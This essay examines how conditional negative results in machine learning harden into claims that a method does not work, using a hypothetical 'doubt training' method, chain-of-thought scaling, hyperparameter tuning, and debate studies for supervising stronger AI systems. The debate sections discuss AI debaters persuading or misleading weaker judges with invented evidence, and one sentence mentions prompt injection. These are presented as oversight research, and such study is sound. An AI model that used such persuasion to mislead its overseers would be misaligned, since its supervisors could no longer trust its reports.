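# How conditional negative results become the claim that a method does not work

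## What a failed experiment says about a method

A negative result is a finding that a method missed its goal, failed to beat a simpler method, or failed a test. Researchers always obtain it with a particular model, task, scoring method and piece of software, and after a limited number of attempts. People who repeat the finding tend to leave out these conditions, until only "X doesn't work" remains. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, researchers have made such claims about sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features, and machine unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge from a trained model. Whether such a claim is sound depends first on how much a single failed experiment can establish.

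Take an invented method called doubt training. A team fine-tunes a language model on examples in which the right reply to a hard question is "I don't know", in the hope that the model will then produce fewer falsehoods. The idea fails, and the team reports:

> Our implementation of doubt training, tried with three learning rates, did not reduce the number of false answers a one-billion-parameter language model gave to 500 medical questions, compared with ordinary fine-tuning.

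A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. Its parameters are the internal numbers that determine the prediction. Training adjusts them in steps to improve the predictions, and fine-tuning is a later, shorter round of training on a narrower set of examples. A hyperparameter is a setting that the researchers choose and that training does not change. One example is the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. *Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 23 settings for its main experiment, including the type of graphics chip. A team's tuning budget is the number of settings it tries before it reports its results. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a rule for scoring them, here the 500 medical questions. The metric is what the rule counts, here false answers. The baseline is the simpler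 or standard method used for comparison, here ordinary fine-tuning.

### From the finding to the slogan

Now cut the conditions one at a time.

| Condition cut | What remains | New claim |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Doubt training, in our own code and with three learning rates tried, did not lower the number of false answers that a one-billion-parameter model gave to medical questions. | False answers did not fall at all. (They may have fallen a good deal, and fallen just as far with ordinary fine-tuning.) |
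| Metric | Doubt training, in our own code and with three learning rates tried, did not help a one-billion-parameter model with medical questions. | No other measure would have shown a benefit, such as how often the model flags a shaky answer. |
| Implementation | Doubt training, with three learning rates tried, did not help a one-billion-parameter model with medical questions. | Anybody's code would have given the same result. |
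| Tuning budget | Doubt training does not help a one-billion-parameter model with medical questions. | No untried setting would have rescued it. |
| Task | Doubt training does not help one-billion-parameter models. | It fails on law, arithmetic and programming too. |
| Model size | Doubt training doesn't work. | It fails on models a thousand times larger, including models that nobody has built yet. |

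Each cut removes a few words, and no shortened sentence looks like a mistake next to the one above it. Halfway down, the tense also changes from "did not" to "does not", which turns a report of an event into a statement about the method.

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, illustrate the same slide with a hypothetical medical study. The study tests GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, with no reasoning mode, tools or web search. Its abstract concludes that "LLMs" (large language models) fail at clinical diagnosis, and a newspaper then reports that "AI" does. Gringras and Salahshoor also audited real evaluations of language models, both favourable and unfavourable, and estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" as a category. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclose whether the reasoning mode was on. They reran none of the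 experiments, so their figures measure how often papers omit conditions, not how often the broad conclusion is false.

The doubt-training experiment supports an existential statement, that at least one version of the method failed under at least one set of conditions. The slogan is a universal statement, that every version fails under all conditions. One success anywhere would refute the universal statement but not the existential one. If a second team gets doubt training to work on a model a hundred times larger, the first team's small model still gave as many false answers as it did before. The two results are compatible, although someone who has heard only "X doesn't work" and "X works" will think one team must be wrong.

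The claim that a method does not work is much broader than the result of one experiment. If each of the six conditions in the table has just three options, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations, and the experiment covers one. Not all of them need to be tested. A failure on medical questions probably carries over to nursing-exam questions, because the method doesn't depend on the difference between them. But anyone who drops a condition from the claim needs a reason of that sort. The checklist for NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to make claims that "reflect how much the results can be expected to generalize to other settings". *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reproduces this checklist.

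In conversation, people who say "X does not work" often mean only that X is unlikely enough to succeed that trying it would be a poor use of the listener's time. A single success does not refute that claim. How much one failure should lower our estimate of the odds is a separate question.

### Four meanings of "doesn't work"

Even with its conditions attached, "doesn't work" can stand for four different findings.

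- The method had no detectable effect. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, switched a model that was answering competition maths questions from one 16-bit number format to a more precise one, and its score went from 50.4 to 50.6.
- The method had an effect, but a smaller one than the baseline's. In the same work, a correction to a training algorithm reached 95% accuracy on the training questions, while training in the more precise format reached 99%.
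- The effect broke under deliberate attack. A 2017 system scored 81 on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, but 39 and 50 on two versions that Jia and Liang had altered to mislead it, according to the figures that Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, collects.
- Someone has argued that success is impossible in principle. Bender and Koller claimed in 2020 that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning.

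These findings call for different responses. The meaning of "no detectable effect" depends on how small an effect the experiment could have detected. Suppose both versions of the model in the doubt-training example get about 30% of the 500 questions wrong. Chance alone then shifts the difference between their scores by roughly 3 percentage points (one standard error, treating the scores as independent), so a real improvement of 3 points could easily go unnoticed.

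Whether a method loses to a baseline depends on the baseline. The correction that stopped at 95% improved on the uncorrected algorithm, which peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another before its accuracy collapsed, but it lost to a better method. Conversely, a method that seems to work against a weak baseline can lose to a stronger one, even though the method itself hasn't changed. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 82 articles on machine learning for the equations of fluid flow. Of these articles, 93% claimed to beat traditional numerical methods, and 79% of those claims relied on weak baselines.

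A failure under attack matters a great deal if somebody has a motive to attack, and perhaps very little otherwise. It is also a finding about the particular systems tested. The SQuAD figures were already out of date when Bowman wrote. XLNet-Base, a model from 2019, scored 69 and 77 on the same two altered sets.

An argument from principle applies the most widely of the four, but only under its own definitions. Bowman accepts Bender and Koller's argument when "meaning" is defined as the relation between language and a world outside it. He points out that, under this definition, the argument doesn't imply anything about how well a model will translate or do any other task that is entirely in text. Other researchers nevertheless cited it as evidence that particular models performed poorly.

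### Why a failure does not show which part is at fault

So far the doubt-training result has at least counted against doubt training. Strictly, it does not do even that. To get from "doubt training reduces falsehoods" to "the score will fall", the team also had to assume that its code matched the method's description, that training ran long enough, that the answer key was right, and that the scoring program did not mark "I'm not sure" as a false answer. Philosophers call these auxiliary assumptions. *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse*, a paper about statistical evidence in a criminal trial, gives the general form:

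H & A₁ & … & Aₙ ⇒ P

Here H is the hypothesis, the As are the auxiliary assumptions and P is the prediction. If P is false, it follows only that H or at least one of the As is false.

In the early twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that a failed prediction in physics counts against the whole group of propositions it followed from, and does not identify the faulty one. One of his examples was Newton's theory that light consists of fast projectiles, which implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault measured the speeds and found the reverse. Many concluded that light does not consist of projectiles. Duhem replied that the faulty proposition might have been an assumption about how matter pulls on the projectiles. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument from physics to all knowledge, so it is usually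 called the Duhem-Quine thesis.

In a recent case from machine learning, the blame for a failure has moved twice. Reinforcement learning is a form of fine-tuning in which a model generates answers and training favours the ones that earn a reward. It is prone to collapse, in which accuracy climbs for a while and then drops sharply. One suspected cause was a mismatch between the fast software that generates the answers and the separate software that computes the parameter updates. In theory, both compute identical probabilities, but they round differently. Several groups treated the mismatch as a problem for the algorithm and designed corrections.

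Qi and colleagues blamed the number format instead. The usual format, BF16, uses 7 of its 16 bits for precision, while the older FP16 uses 10, which makes its steps eight times finer. They tested on 1,460 maths questions that the starting model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound algorithm should be able to reach nearly 100%. The standard algorithm, GRPO, collapsed in BF16, but in FP16 the algorithms they compared became almost indistinguishable. They also found and fixed a bug in one framework's version of GRPO. Someone who had seen only the BF16 runs could have concluded that GRPO was unstable, when much of the instability came from rounding.

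Four months later, Zhang and colleagues tried FP16 in their own setup, and training collapsed much as it had in BF16. Lowering the learning rate partway through training kept it stable. The two teams also got different results with one of the earlier corrections, token-level truncated importance sampling, which reweights each piece of text to compensate for the mismatch. Qi's team saw training collapse even with this correction, while Zhang's team found it was the only one they compared that prevented collapse. The teams used different models and training questions, and neither paper gives reason to doubt the other's measurements. Zhang's result does count against the claim in Qi's introduction that the switch to FP16 is "universally applicable". But it would be just as hasty to conclude from Zhang's runs that FP16 doesn't help, since Qi's team saw gains across several model families and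 sizes.

If a failure never identifies its cause, a method's supporters can blame the code or the tuning forever. An example from astronomy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* shows that this kind of defence can be right or wrong. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory, dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune. When Mercury strayed, they kept the theory again and proposed a planet called Vulcan, but Vulcan did not exist and the theory was at fault. Laudan sensibly argues in *Demystifying Underdetermination* that being able to reconcile a hypothesis with the evidence does not make it reasonable to hold. Duhem's argument shows that the doubt-training team has not refuted its method by logic alone, but it gives no reason to think the method is any good.

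Testing the auxiliary assumptions separately narrows the blame. *Model Choice and Crucial Tests* (2018), a study of the discovery of the Higgs boson, describes particle physicists doing this, in some cases before their collider existed. Duhem compared a physicist with a faulty theory to a doctor, who has to diagnose the patient as a whole, rather than a watchmaker, who can take the watch apart. Machine-learning researchers are often closer to the watchmaker, because they can swap one component and rerun everything else. *Unsatz* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents on scientific discovery, takes hypotheses from agents that failed and fits them to the experiments of an agent that had solved the same problem. The hypotheses then passed the hidden tests in only 11 of 197 cases, so in most cases the hypothesis was at fault, whatever the quality of the agent's own experiments.

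The doubt-training team could do a similar check by running its code on a model where another group has already made the method work. If the method failed there too, the team would have reason to suspect the code. If it worked, the team could more confidently blame the small model or the medical questions for the original failure. Lee sorts failures into flawed methodology, sound null results, and ambiguous cases where nobody can tell which of the two it is. Without such a check, the doubt-training result is an ambiguous case.

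## Failures that depend on model size or task

If the doubt-training team runs that check and finds that its code is fine, the most likely explanations for the failure are the small model and the medical questions. The team then has to decide what to say about bigger models and other questions. Several methods that failed on small language models later worked on large ones. Two studies of debate, a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, got negative results, and two later studies got positive ones. All four used questions from the same dataset.

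### Results that reversed as models grew

The best-known reversal concerns chain-of-thought prompting. A prompt is the text a user gives a model, and often includes a few solved examples. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added the working to each example. For a problem about tennis balls, they wrote that two cans of three balls make six and that five plus six is eleven, instead of giving only the answer, 11. They wrote eight such examples and tested them on maths word problems, using models with 350 million to 540 billion parameters.

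"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" tested whether models solve problems better when the examples in their prompt show the working. Gains appeared only at around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models produced fluent but illogical working and scored lower than they did with ordinary examples. On GSM8K, a benchmark of maths word problems, the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion) and the largest PaLM model (540 billion) more than doubled their scores, and PaLM set a new record. A team that could afford only a 7-billion-parameter model would have got a sound negative result for the same method. The benefit also depended on the task, and was tiny or negative on problems that take a single step of arithmetic.

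*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, also from 2022, calls a technique "emergent" if it is useless or harmful until the model is large enough. A survey, *Reasoning with Language Model Prompting* (2022), soon turned the threshold into a rule, stating that below 100 billion parameters the method "will yield no performance gain and may even be detrimental". But *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that PaLM models with 8 billion or more parameters benefited from the method on almost all of a different set of tasks. The survey also says that training on computer code may bring out the ability. The figure of 100 billion therefore applied to particular models and particular maths problems.

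Preference training has a similar history. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training then favours answers that this second model scores highly. Researchers worried that this would make a model worse at everything else, an effect known as the alignment tax. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) measured it in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The small models had a severe alignment tax, with lower scores on a wide variety of tests. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before the training when the prompt contained no solved examples, and equally well when it contained some.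 In a footnote, Bai and colleagues warn that naively extrapolating from alignment research on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions.

The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which models perform worse as they get larger. The organisers received more than eighty submissions and gave awards to eleven, after tests on models with up to 280 billion parameters. One of the eleven tasks instructs the model to treat numbers as text and asks for the first digit of "998+109". The correct answer is 9, but a model that does the sum gets 1,107 and will probably answer 1.

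Wei, Kim and colleagues ran all eleven tasks on PaLM models with 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. Training the largest had taken about five times as much computation as training any model in the contest. As size increased, performance kept falling on four tasks, fell and then rose in a U-shaped curve on six, and rose throughout on one. They suggested, but did not test, that each task contains a distractor, such as doing the sum. On this account, small models can do neither the distractor nor the real task, medium-sized models do the distractor instead of the real task, and large models can ignore the distractor. The digit question was one of the four tasks on which performance kept falling, but a single solved example in the prompt stopped the decline.

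A large model can still do poorly on a task with a U-shaped curve. On several of the six tasks, the 540-billion-parameter model did about as badly as the smallest one, or worse. Performance can also improve with size at first and then get worse. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), which reports on the contest, describes this pattern on a test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model is processing. A success on small models can therefore also disappear in larger ones.

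All these results date from 2022 and 2023 and come from models that are long out of date. They show that model size can reverse a result, but the sizes at which this happened are a poor guide to current models, which were trained differently. More recent experiments on debate give evidence that the conclusion about a method can change with a model's ability.

### Debate on the same questions, with opposite verdicts

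Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either picks a winner. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which would make telling the truth the best way to win.

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested an early version of debate with people in every role. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset of mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words, and each was reduced to the right answer and one tempting wrong answer. Fourteen freelance writers read the stories and argued for one answer or the other in up to 500 characters, with one to three excerpts as evidence. The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds with the story before choosing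 an answer. They saw the story alone, the story with the excerpts, or the story with both the excerpts and the arguments.

Excerpts helped the judges, but adding arguments did not help further. On about half of the questions, the wrong answer had met both of the team's criteria for being tempting. Judges got 68.0% of these right with the story alone, 73.3% with excerpts, and 71.7% with excerpts and arguments. Parrish and colleagues wrote that the finding was "not strong evidence against the broad potential usefulness" of debate. They suspected that the arguments had not helped because the writers did not rebut each other.

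Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues then added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They hired ten writers to produce counter-arguments and kept the 16 judges who had done best in a pilot. The judges had up to five minutes for each decision and could abstain. Under the simpler of two payment schemes, they were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% once they had read the counter-arguments too. The team found no significant effect on accuracy. They write in the abstract that for reading-comprehension questions "debate is not a helpful format", but in the conclusion they leave open that it might help elsewhere, for example on highly technical tasks.

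The next positive result, in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), came from inside that boundary. The study also used QuALITY, and two of the researchers had worked on the two-turn study. This time the judge saw only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. Most of the debaters came from New York University's debate team. The judge could question them and could end the debate at any point, but each extra round slightly reduced the judge's score.

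Michael and colleagues also used a new baseline called consultancy, where the judge questions a single adviser who has to defend the wrong answer half of the time. Judges reached the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. A gap at least that large would arise about 4% of the time if debate made no difference (p = 0.04).

Debate lost its advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy, so the paper contains a negative result despite its encouraging title. Looking for causes, Michael and colleagues found that GPT-4 quoted the story less than half as densely as people did and kept repeating quotations. As a consultant, it was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. Michael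 and colleagues suggested that more capable models or a better prompt might change the outcome (the next section discusses how much tuning can rescue a method).

Three months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported success with AI debaters, chiefly GPT-4 Turbo. The model wrote 16 drafts of each argument, and a preference model picked the most persuasive. Software marked which quotations actually appeared in the story. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. For AI judges the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%.

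| What differed | Parrish and colleagues, both studies | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues | Did anyone test whether it matters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Freelance writers | Mostly competitive student debaters; GPT-4 in a second experiment | Language models, chiefly GPT-4 Turbo | Yes. More persuasive AI debaters made the judge more accurate. |
| Length | One argument each, then one rebuttal | Until the judge stopped, 2.7 rounds on average | Three rounds | Yes. Extra rounds did not help. |
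| Questions from the judge | No | Yes | In one version | Yes. They made no difference to human judges. |
| Judge's access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds or five minutes | Quoted passages only | Quoted passages only | No. This is conjecture. |
| Baseline | The same excerpts without arguments | One adviser, wrong half of the time | The same kind of adviser, and no help at all | In part, with an AI judge. |

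Michael and colleagues suggested three reasons why their result differed from that of Parrish and colleagues, but tested none of them. Their debates had no fixed length, their judges could ask questions, and their judges could not read the story. Khan and colleagues then tested features similar to the first two, and neither helped. Human judges were equally accurate whether or not they could intervene. AI judges did best after one or two rounds, and the weaker ones got worse after that. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also reports equal accuracy for debates of one and two turns. These tests don't quite settle whether leaving the length open helps, because a debater who knows which round is last can lie in it safely, and Michael's debaters never knew which round would be last.

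The remaining explanation, the judge's access to the story, is plausible. A judge who can skim the whole text for 90 seconds may gain little from hearing two people argue about it. But none of these studies varied the judge's access while keeping everything else the same.

The studies also used different baselines. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help a judge who already has good excerpts, while Michael and colleagues asked whether two opposed advisers are better than one unreliable adviser. The answer can be no to the first question and yes to the second. An appendix by Khan and colleagues reports a test much closer to Parrish's question, in which a GPT-4 Turbo judge saw only quotations, only arguments, or both. The judge was much more accurate with quotations alone than with both, because free text gave the debater on the wrong side more room to persuade. This is a stronger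 form of Parrish's finding that arguments add nothing to well-chosen excerpts, and it comes from one of the two studies that people would cite against that finding.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* includes a tougher baseline called double consultancy, in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer but the two sides never respond to each other. On hard questions, the judge was right 65.7% of the time with debate, 62.0% with double consultancy and 56.7% with a single consultant. On easy questions, the judge was right 82.5%, 82.2% and 73.5% of the time. Most of debate's lead over the single consultant therefore came from hearing both sides rather than from their exchange. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that other researchers have since criticised the single-consultant setup as a baseline.

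### Where debate stands in 2026

In all the studies discussed so far, the judges were at a disadvantage because they had not read the story. Supervising a more capable AI system is harder, since the judge may have all the facts and still fail to follow the reasoning. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) covered a wide range of tasks and replaced the human judges with weak language models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) summarises that work as covering when weak models can and cannot judge strong ones effectively.

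Michael and colleagues had pointed out that their judges began with no opinion about the stories. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate helped judges assess claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people tend to have opinions already. These judges could not see the scientific articles behind the AI systems' arguments, so they had to rely on the arguments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate also helps weak judges whose verdicts serve as rewards for a stronger model.

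Other recent results are less favourable to debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a cooperative procedure in which two AI advisers work through their disagreement step by step. The cooperative procedure beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but trailed it by 3.7% and 2.8% with two stronger judges. These figures come from a single pair of advisers, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so they may not hold for others. If they do, debate does worse than the cooperative procedure where people most want to use it, when the judge is much weaker than the systems it supervises.

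*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) compares each judge's accuracy before and after the debate, so judges get no credit for already knowing the answer. People became more accurate, but AI judges showed no comparable gain in most settings, and their results varied by model. In one setting, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.85% to 90.40% (p = .044), while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95% (p = .068, above the usual .05 threshold). The title is broader than these results, since GPT-5.2, one of the AI judges, did improve.

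The AI judges here also started out much more accurate. They were right about 85% of the time before any debate, compared with 48% for the unaided AI judges in Khan's study. A debate that supplies missing facts can help a judge who is guessing much more than one who is usually right already.

Several experiments show that debate helps human judges on questions about fiction and on disputed factual claims. The evidence for AI judges is mixed, which is a serious gap because Michael and colleagues expect debate to become a training method in which an AI judge gives most of the verdicts. "Debate works" would be a poor summary of the later studies, just as "debate doesn't work" was never a fair summary of the 2022 ones.

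### How far a failure can be extrapolated

A failure at one size says very little about the direction in which the effect is moving. Suppose that doubt training made the one-billion-parameter model worse, raising its share of false answers by 4 percentage points compared with ordinary fine-tuning. The team then repeats the experiment with models a tenth as large and ten times as large. Here are two of the many patterns it might find:

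| Parameters | Extra false answers, pattern A | Extra false answers, pattern B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 6 points | 2 points |
| 1 billion | 4 points | 4 points |
| 10 billion | 2 points | 6 points |

In pattern A, the harm shrinks by 2 points with every tenfold increase in size. If that continues, the harm reaches zero at 100 billion parameters, and doubt training starts to help beyond that. In pattern B, the harm grows with size. The middle row is the same in both patterns, so a team that tested only the one-billion model could not tell them apart.

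Three sizes may not be enough either. A trend across sizes is much more informative than a single result, but only if the measurements are precise enough to show it. With 500 questions, the standard error of each difference is still about 3 points, so the standard error of the slope across the three sizes is 3/√2, or about 2 points per tenfold increase. This is as large as the slope itself. The team would need about 9,000 questions at each size to reduce that error to half a point.

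A trend that holds across several orders of magnitude in model size can still reverse in larger models. Performance on the eleven prize-winning inverse-scaling tasks had fallen over such a range, but when Wei, Kim and colleagues tested a larger model, PaLM, it still fell with size on only four of them. Seven in eleven is not a reliable estimate of how often such trends reverse, because the organisers had picked these tasks for their striking declines, and some of the most striking curves in any collection will be partly due to luck. PaLM also belonged to a different model family with its own training data, so size was not the only thing that had changed.

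Knowing why a method failed helps most in judging whether the failure will last. When Wei, Wang and colleagues examined PaLM's mistakes with chain-of-thought prompting, they found that scaling the model from 62 to 540 billion parameters fixed many of the cases where it skipped a step or misunderstood the question. Small models lacked an ability that the method needs, and larger models had more of it, so this kind of failure should not be expected to last. Michael and colleagues similarly attributed the lack of an advantage for AI debate to GPT-4's weak arguments, and Khan's result with stronger debaters supported this explanation.

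The same reasoning applies to tasks. Parrish and colleagues reasonably treated reading comprehension as the relevant category, but questions about a story turned out to test debate quite differently depending on whether the judge could skim the story or couldn't see it.

Some failures should persist however large the model is. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a debater arguing for the wrong answer could invent a different version of the story, and a judge who had never read the original would have no way to tell. A more capable debater would only invent a more convincing version. If debate failed under those conditions with a small model, it would be reasonable to expect it to fail with a large one.

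## Failures that depend on how much tuning was done

The doubt-training team tried three learning rates. Even if its code is sound and its model large enough, the method may have failed only because none of those rates suited it. Teams normally report a method's best score among the settings they tried, so the score depends on the search as well as the method.

### The odds of missing a setting that works

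Suppose doubt training works at 10% of the possible settings and the team picks settings at random. Each trial fails with probability 0.9, so n independent trials all fail with probability 0.9ⁿ.

| Trials | Chance that all of them miss |
|---|---|
| 3 | 73% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 50 | 0.5% |

With three trials, the team would probably report that a working method had failed. It would need 29 trials to bring the risk of this error below 5%.

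The same arithmetic shows how much a run of failures rules out. If a share p of the settings works, n trials all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With three trials, this probability stays above 5% until p reaches 63%, so three failures are compatible with a method that works at more than half of its settings. With 50 trials, the probability falls to 5% when p is only 5.8%, so 50 failures are good evidence that a method is at least hard to get working.

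Teams rarely pick settings at random, and an experienced team will beat these odds because it starts near values that have worked before. But the calculation covers only the range the team searched. If doubt training needs an unusual batch size (the number of examples used in each update) and the team varies only the learning rate, it won't find a setting that works, however many trials it runs.

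### The expected best score

Dodge, Card and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that researchers report the best score they would expect after n random trials, for every n up to the number they ran. The formula is:

E[best of n] = Σᵥ v · [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

Here V is the score at a randomly chosen setting, and the sum runs over every possible score v. P(V ≤ v)ⁿ is the chance that all n scores are v or lower. Subtracting the chance that all of them are below v leaves the chance that the best score is exactly v. A team can estimate these probabilities from the trials it has already run, so plotting the curve requires no more trials.

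Suppose models are scored by the percentage of the 500 medical questions on which they avoid a false answer. Ordinary fine-tuning scores 65 at half of its settings and 70 at the other half, while doubt training scores 60 at 90% of its settings and 80 at the other 10%. After five trials, there is a 59% chance that every doubt training run has scored 60, so its expected best score is 0.59 × 60 + 0.41 × 80 = 68.2.

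| Trials for each method | Ordinary fine-tuning | Doubt training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.5 | 62.0 |
| 5 | 69.8 | 68.2 |
| 7 | 70.0 | 70.4 |
| 20 | 70.0 | 77.6 |
| 50 | 70.0 | 79.9 |

Doubt training is behind at five trials, slightly ahead at seven and far ahead at twenty, although neither method has changed.

Dodge and colleagues found such reversals in real comparisons. On a task that sorts film reviews into five grades, logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, had a higher expected score than a neural network below about ten trials, and a lower one above that. They also re-examined a published finding that people should leave ELMo's parameters fixed instead of fine-tuning them. ELMo was an early language model whose internal representations other systems could use as input. In their own setup, the finding held for between about six hours and one day of computing. With ten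 days, fine-tuning did better, and with under two hours it was better not to use ELMo at all.

However, Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the estimate is biased. They found that it tends to be too low and derived an unbiased replacement.

### How the case against Adam fell apart

Between 2017 and 2019, researchers reached opposite conclusions about one of the most widely used tools in machine learning, largely because they had searched different settings. An optimizer is the rule by which training changes a model's parameters. Plain gradient descent calculates how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly (the gradient) and moves each parameter in the direction that reduces the error, by an amount proportional to its gradient. A variant called momentum also carries over part of the previous steps. Adaptive methods, of which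 Adam is the best known, rescale the step for each parameter separately:

step = learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the parameter's recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017), in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning*, compared two non-adaptive methods with three adaptive ones on four tasks: classifying images, predicting the text of *War and Peace* letter by letter, and analysing the grammar of sentences in two different ways. The adaptive methods did worse on new data, even when they fitted the training data as well or better. The gap was widest on images, where the best non-adaptive method misclassified 7.65% and the best adaptive one 9.60%. It was tiny on one of the grammar tasks, with scores of 91.24 and 91.11. Wilson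 and colleagues concluded from these experiments that "adaptive methods are not advantageous for machine learning".

They had tuned every method to the same extent. For each, they tried at least five initial learning rates, adding more whenever the best was at the edge of the range, and tuned how the rate fell during training. They left the other settings, including Adam's momentum settings and ε, at their defaults because searching over every setting was infeasible and the learning rate and its decay had mattered most.

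Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, reran the image task with Wilson's code. When they tuned only the initial learning rate, they found the same gap. When they also tuned momentum and ε, all four optimizers they compared reached almost the same error. In their own setup, which used a different schedule for lowering the learning rate, tuning that schedule was enough to close the gap.

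Adam's constant ε is meant to prevent division by zero, but a large ε also makes Adam behave almost like momentum. Suppose one parameter has gradients of about 1 and another has gradients of about 0.01. With ε at its usual value of 0.00000001, Adam divides each gradient by its own size, and both parameters take steps of the same length. With ε at 1,000, Adam divides both by roughly 1,000, and the first parameter's step is 100 times as long as the second's, as it would be with momentum. A larger learning rate then makes up for the division. A fully tuned Adam therefore can't do worse than momentum. By fixing ε, Wilson and colleagues had excluded the settings at which the two methods nearly coincide. Across four of Choi's tasks, the best value of ε varied by ten orders of magnitude. Fixing any setting can hide a success in this way, including how strongly researchers steer a model with a sparse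 autoencoder.

Choi and colleagues did not rerun the two grammar tasks, and they warn that their own results also depend on their tuning procedure. They suggest treating Adam with ε fixed and Adam with ε tuned as two different optimizers. Wilson's measurements then remain correct for Adam with ε fixed, but they don't support a conclusion about adaptive methods in general. AdamW, a version of Adam, later became the dominant optimizer for training language models.

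### PPO and the setup around it

A dispute about training on human preferences depended on similar details. Reinforcement learning from human feedback traditionally used the PPO (proximal policy optimization) algorithm. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a second model to predict people's preferences. By 2024, DPO had many of the best results on academic benchmarks, although the developers of ChatGPT and Claude had used PPO. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* whether PPO's poor results were the fault of the method.

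They began with an ordinary PPO setup and made three changes. They rescaled the training signal within each batch (advantage normalization), enlarged the batches from 64 answers, and updated the reference model so that it slowly followed the model in training. The reference model starts as a copy of the original model, and PPO discourages the trained model from straying from it. The table gives the percentage of programming problems in the APPS benchmark that a 34-billion-parameter model solved within five attempts.

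| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Ordinary PPO | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| + rescaled signal | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| + larger batches | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| + moving reference model | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |
| DPO, repeated on the model's own answers | 34.2 | 9.3 | 3.7 |

Someone who had stopped at ordinary PPO would have concluded that it more than halves a model's success on easy problems and loses badly to DPO. Only the batch size is a tuning choice in the narrow sense, and the other two changes belong to the implementation, but someone who read only that "PPO failed" could not tell that any of the three was missing. The changes hardly mattered in dialogue, where ordinary PPO scored 0.706 on the team's measure of answer quality, the improved version scored 0.718, and DPO scored 0.611. The setup can therefore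 explain why PPO failed on code, but PPO did not fail in Xu's own dialogue experiments.

Xu and colleagues also tuned DPO less thoroughly, using one learning rate throughout and searching only over the batch size. In a separate check, varying β, which controls how closely the model stays to its starting point, made little difference. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik (2026) later found that DPO's results depend strongly on settings such as the learning rate and β, and that these need tuning for each model, dataset and goal. On CodeContest, a harder programming benchmark, Xu's DPO model wrote meaningless code and solved none of the problems. A badly chosen learning rate could cause that kind of collapse, but the paper doesn't show whether it did.

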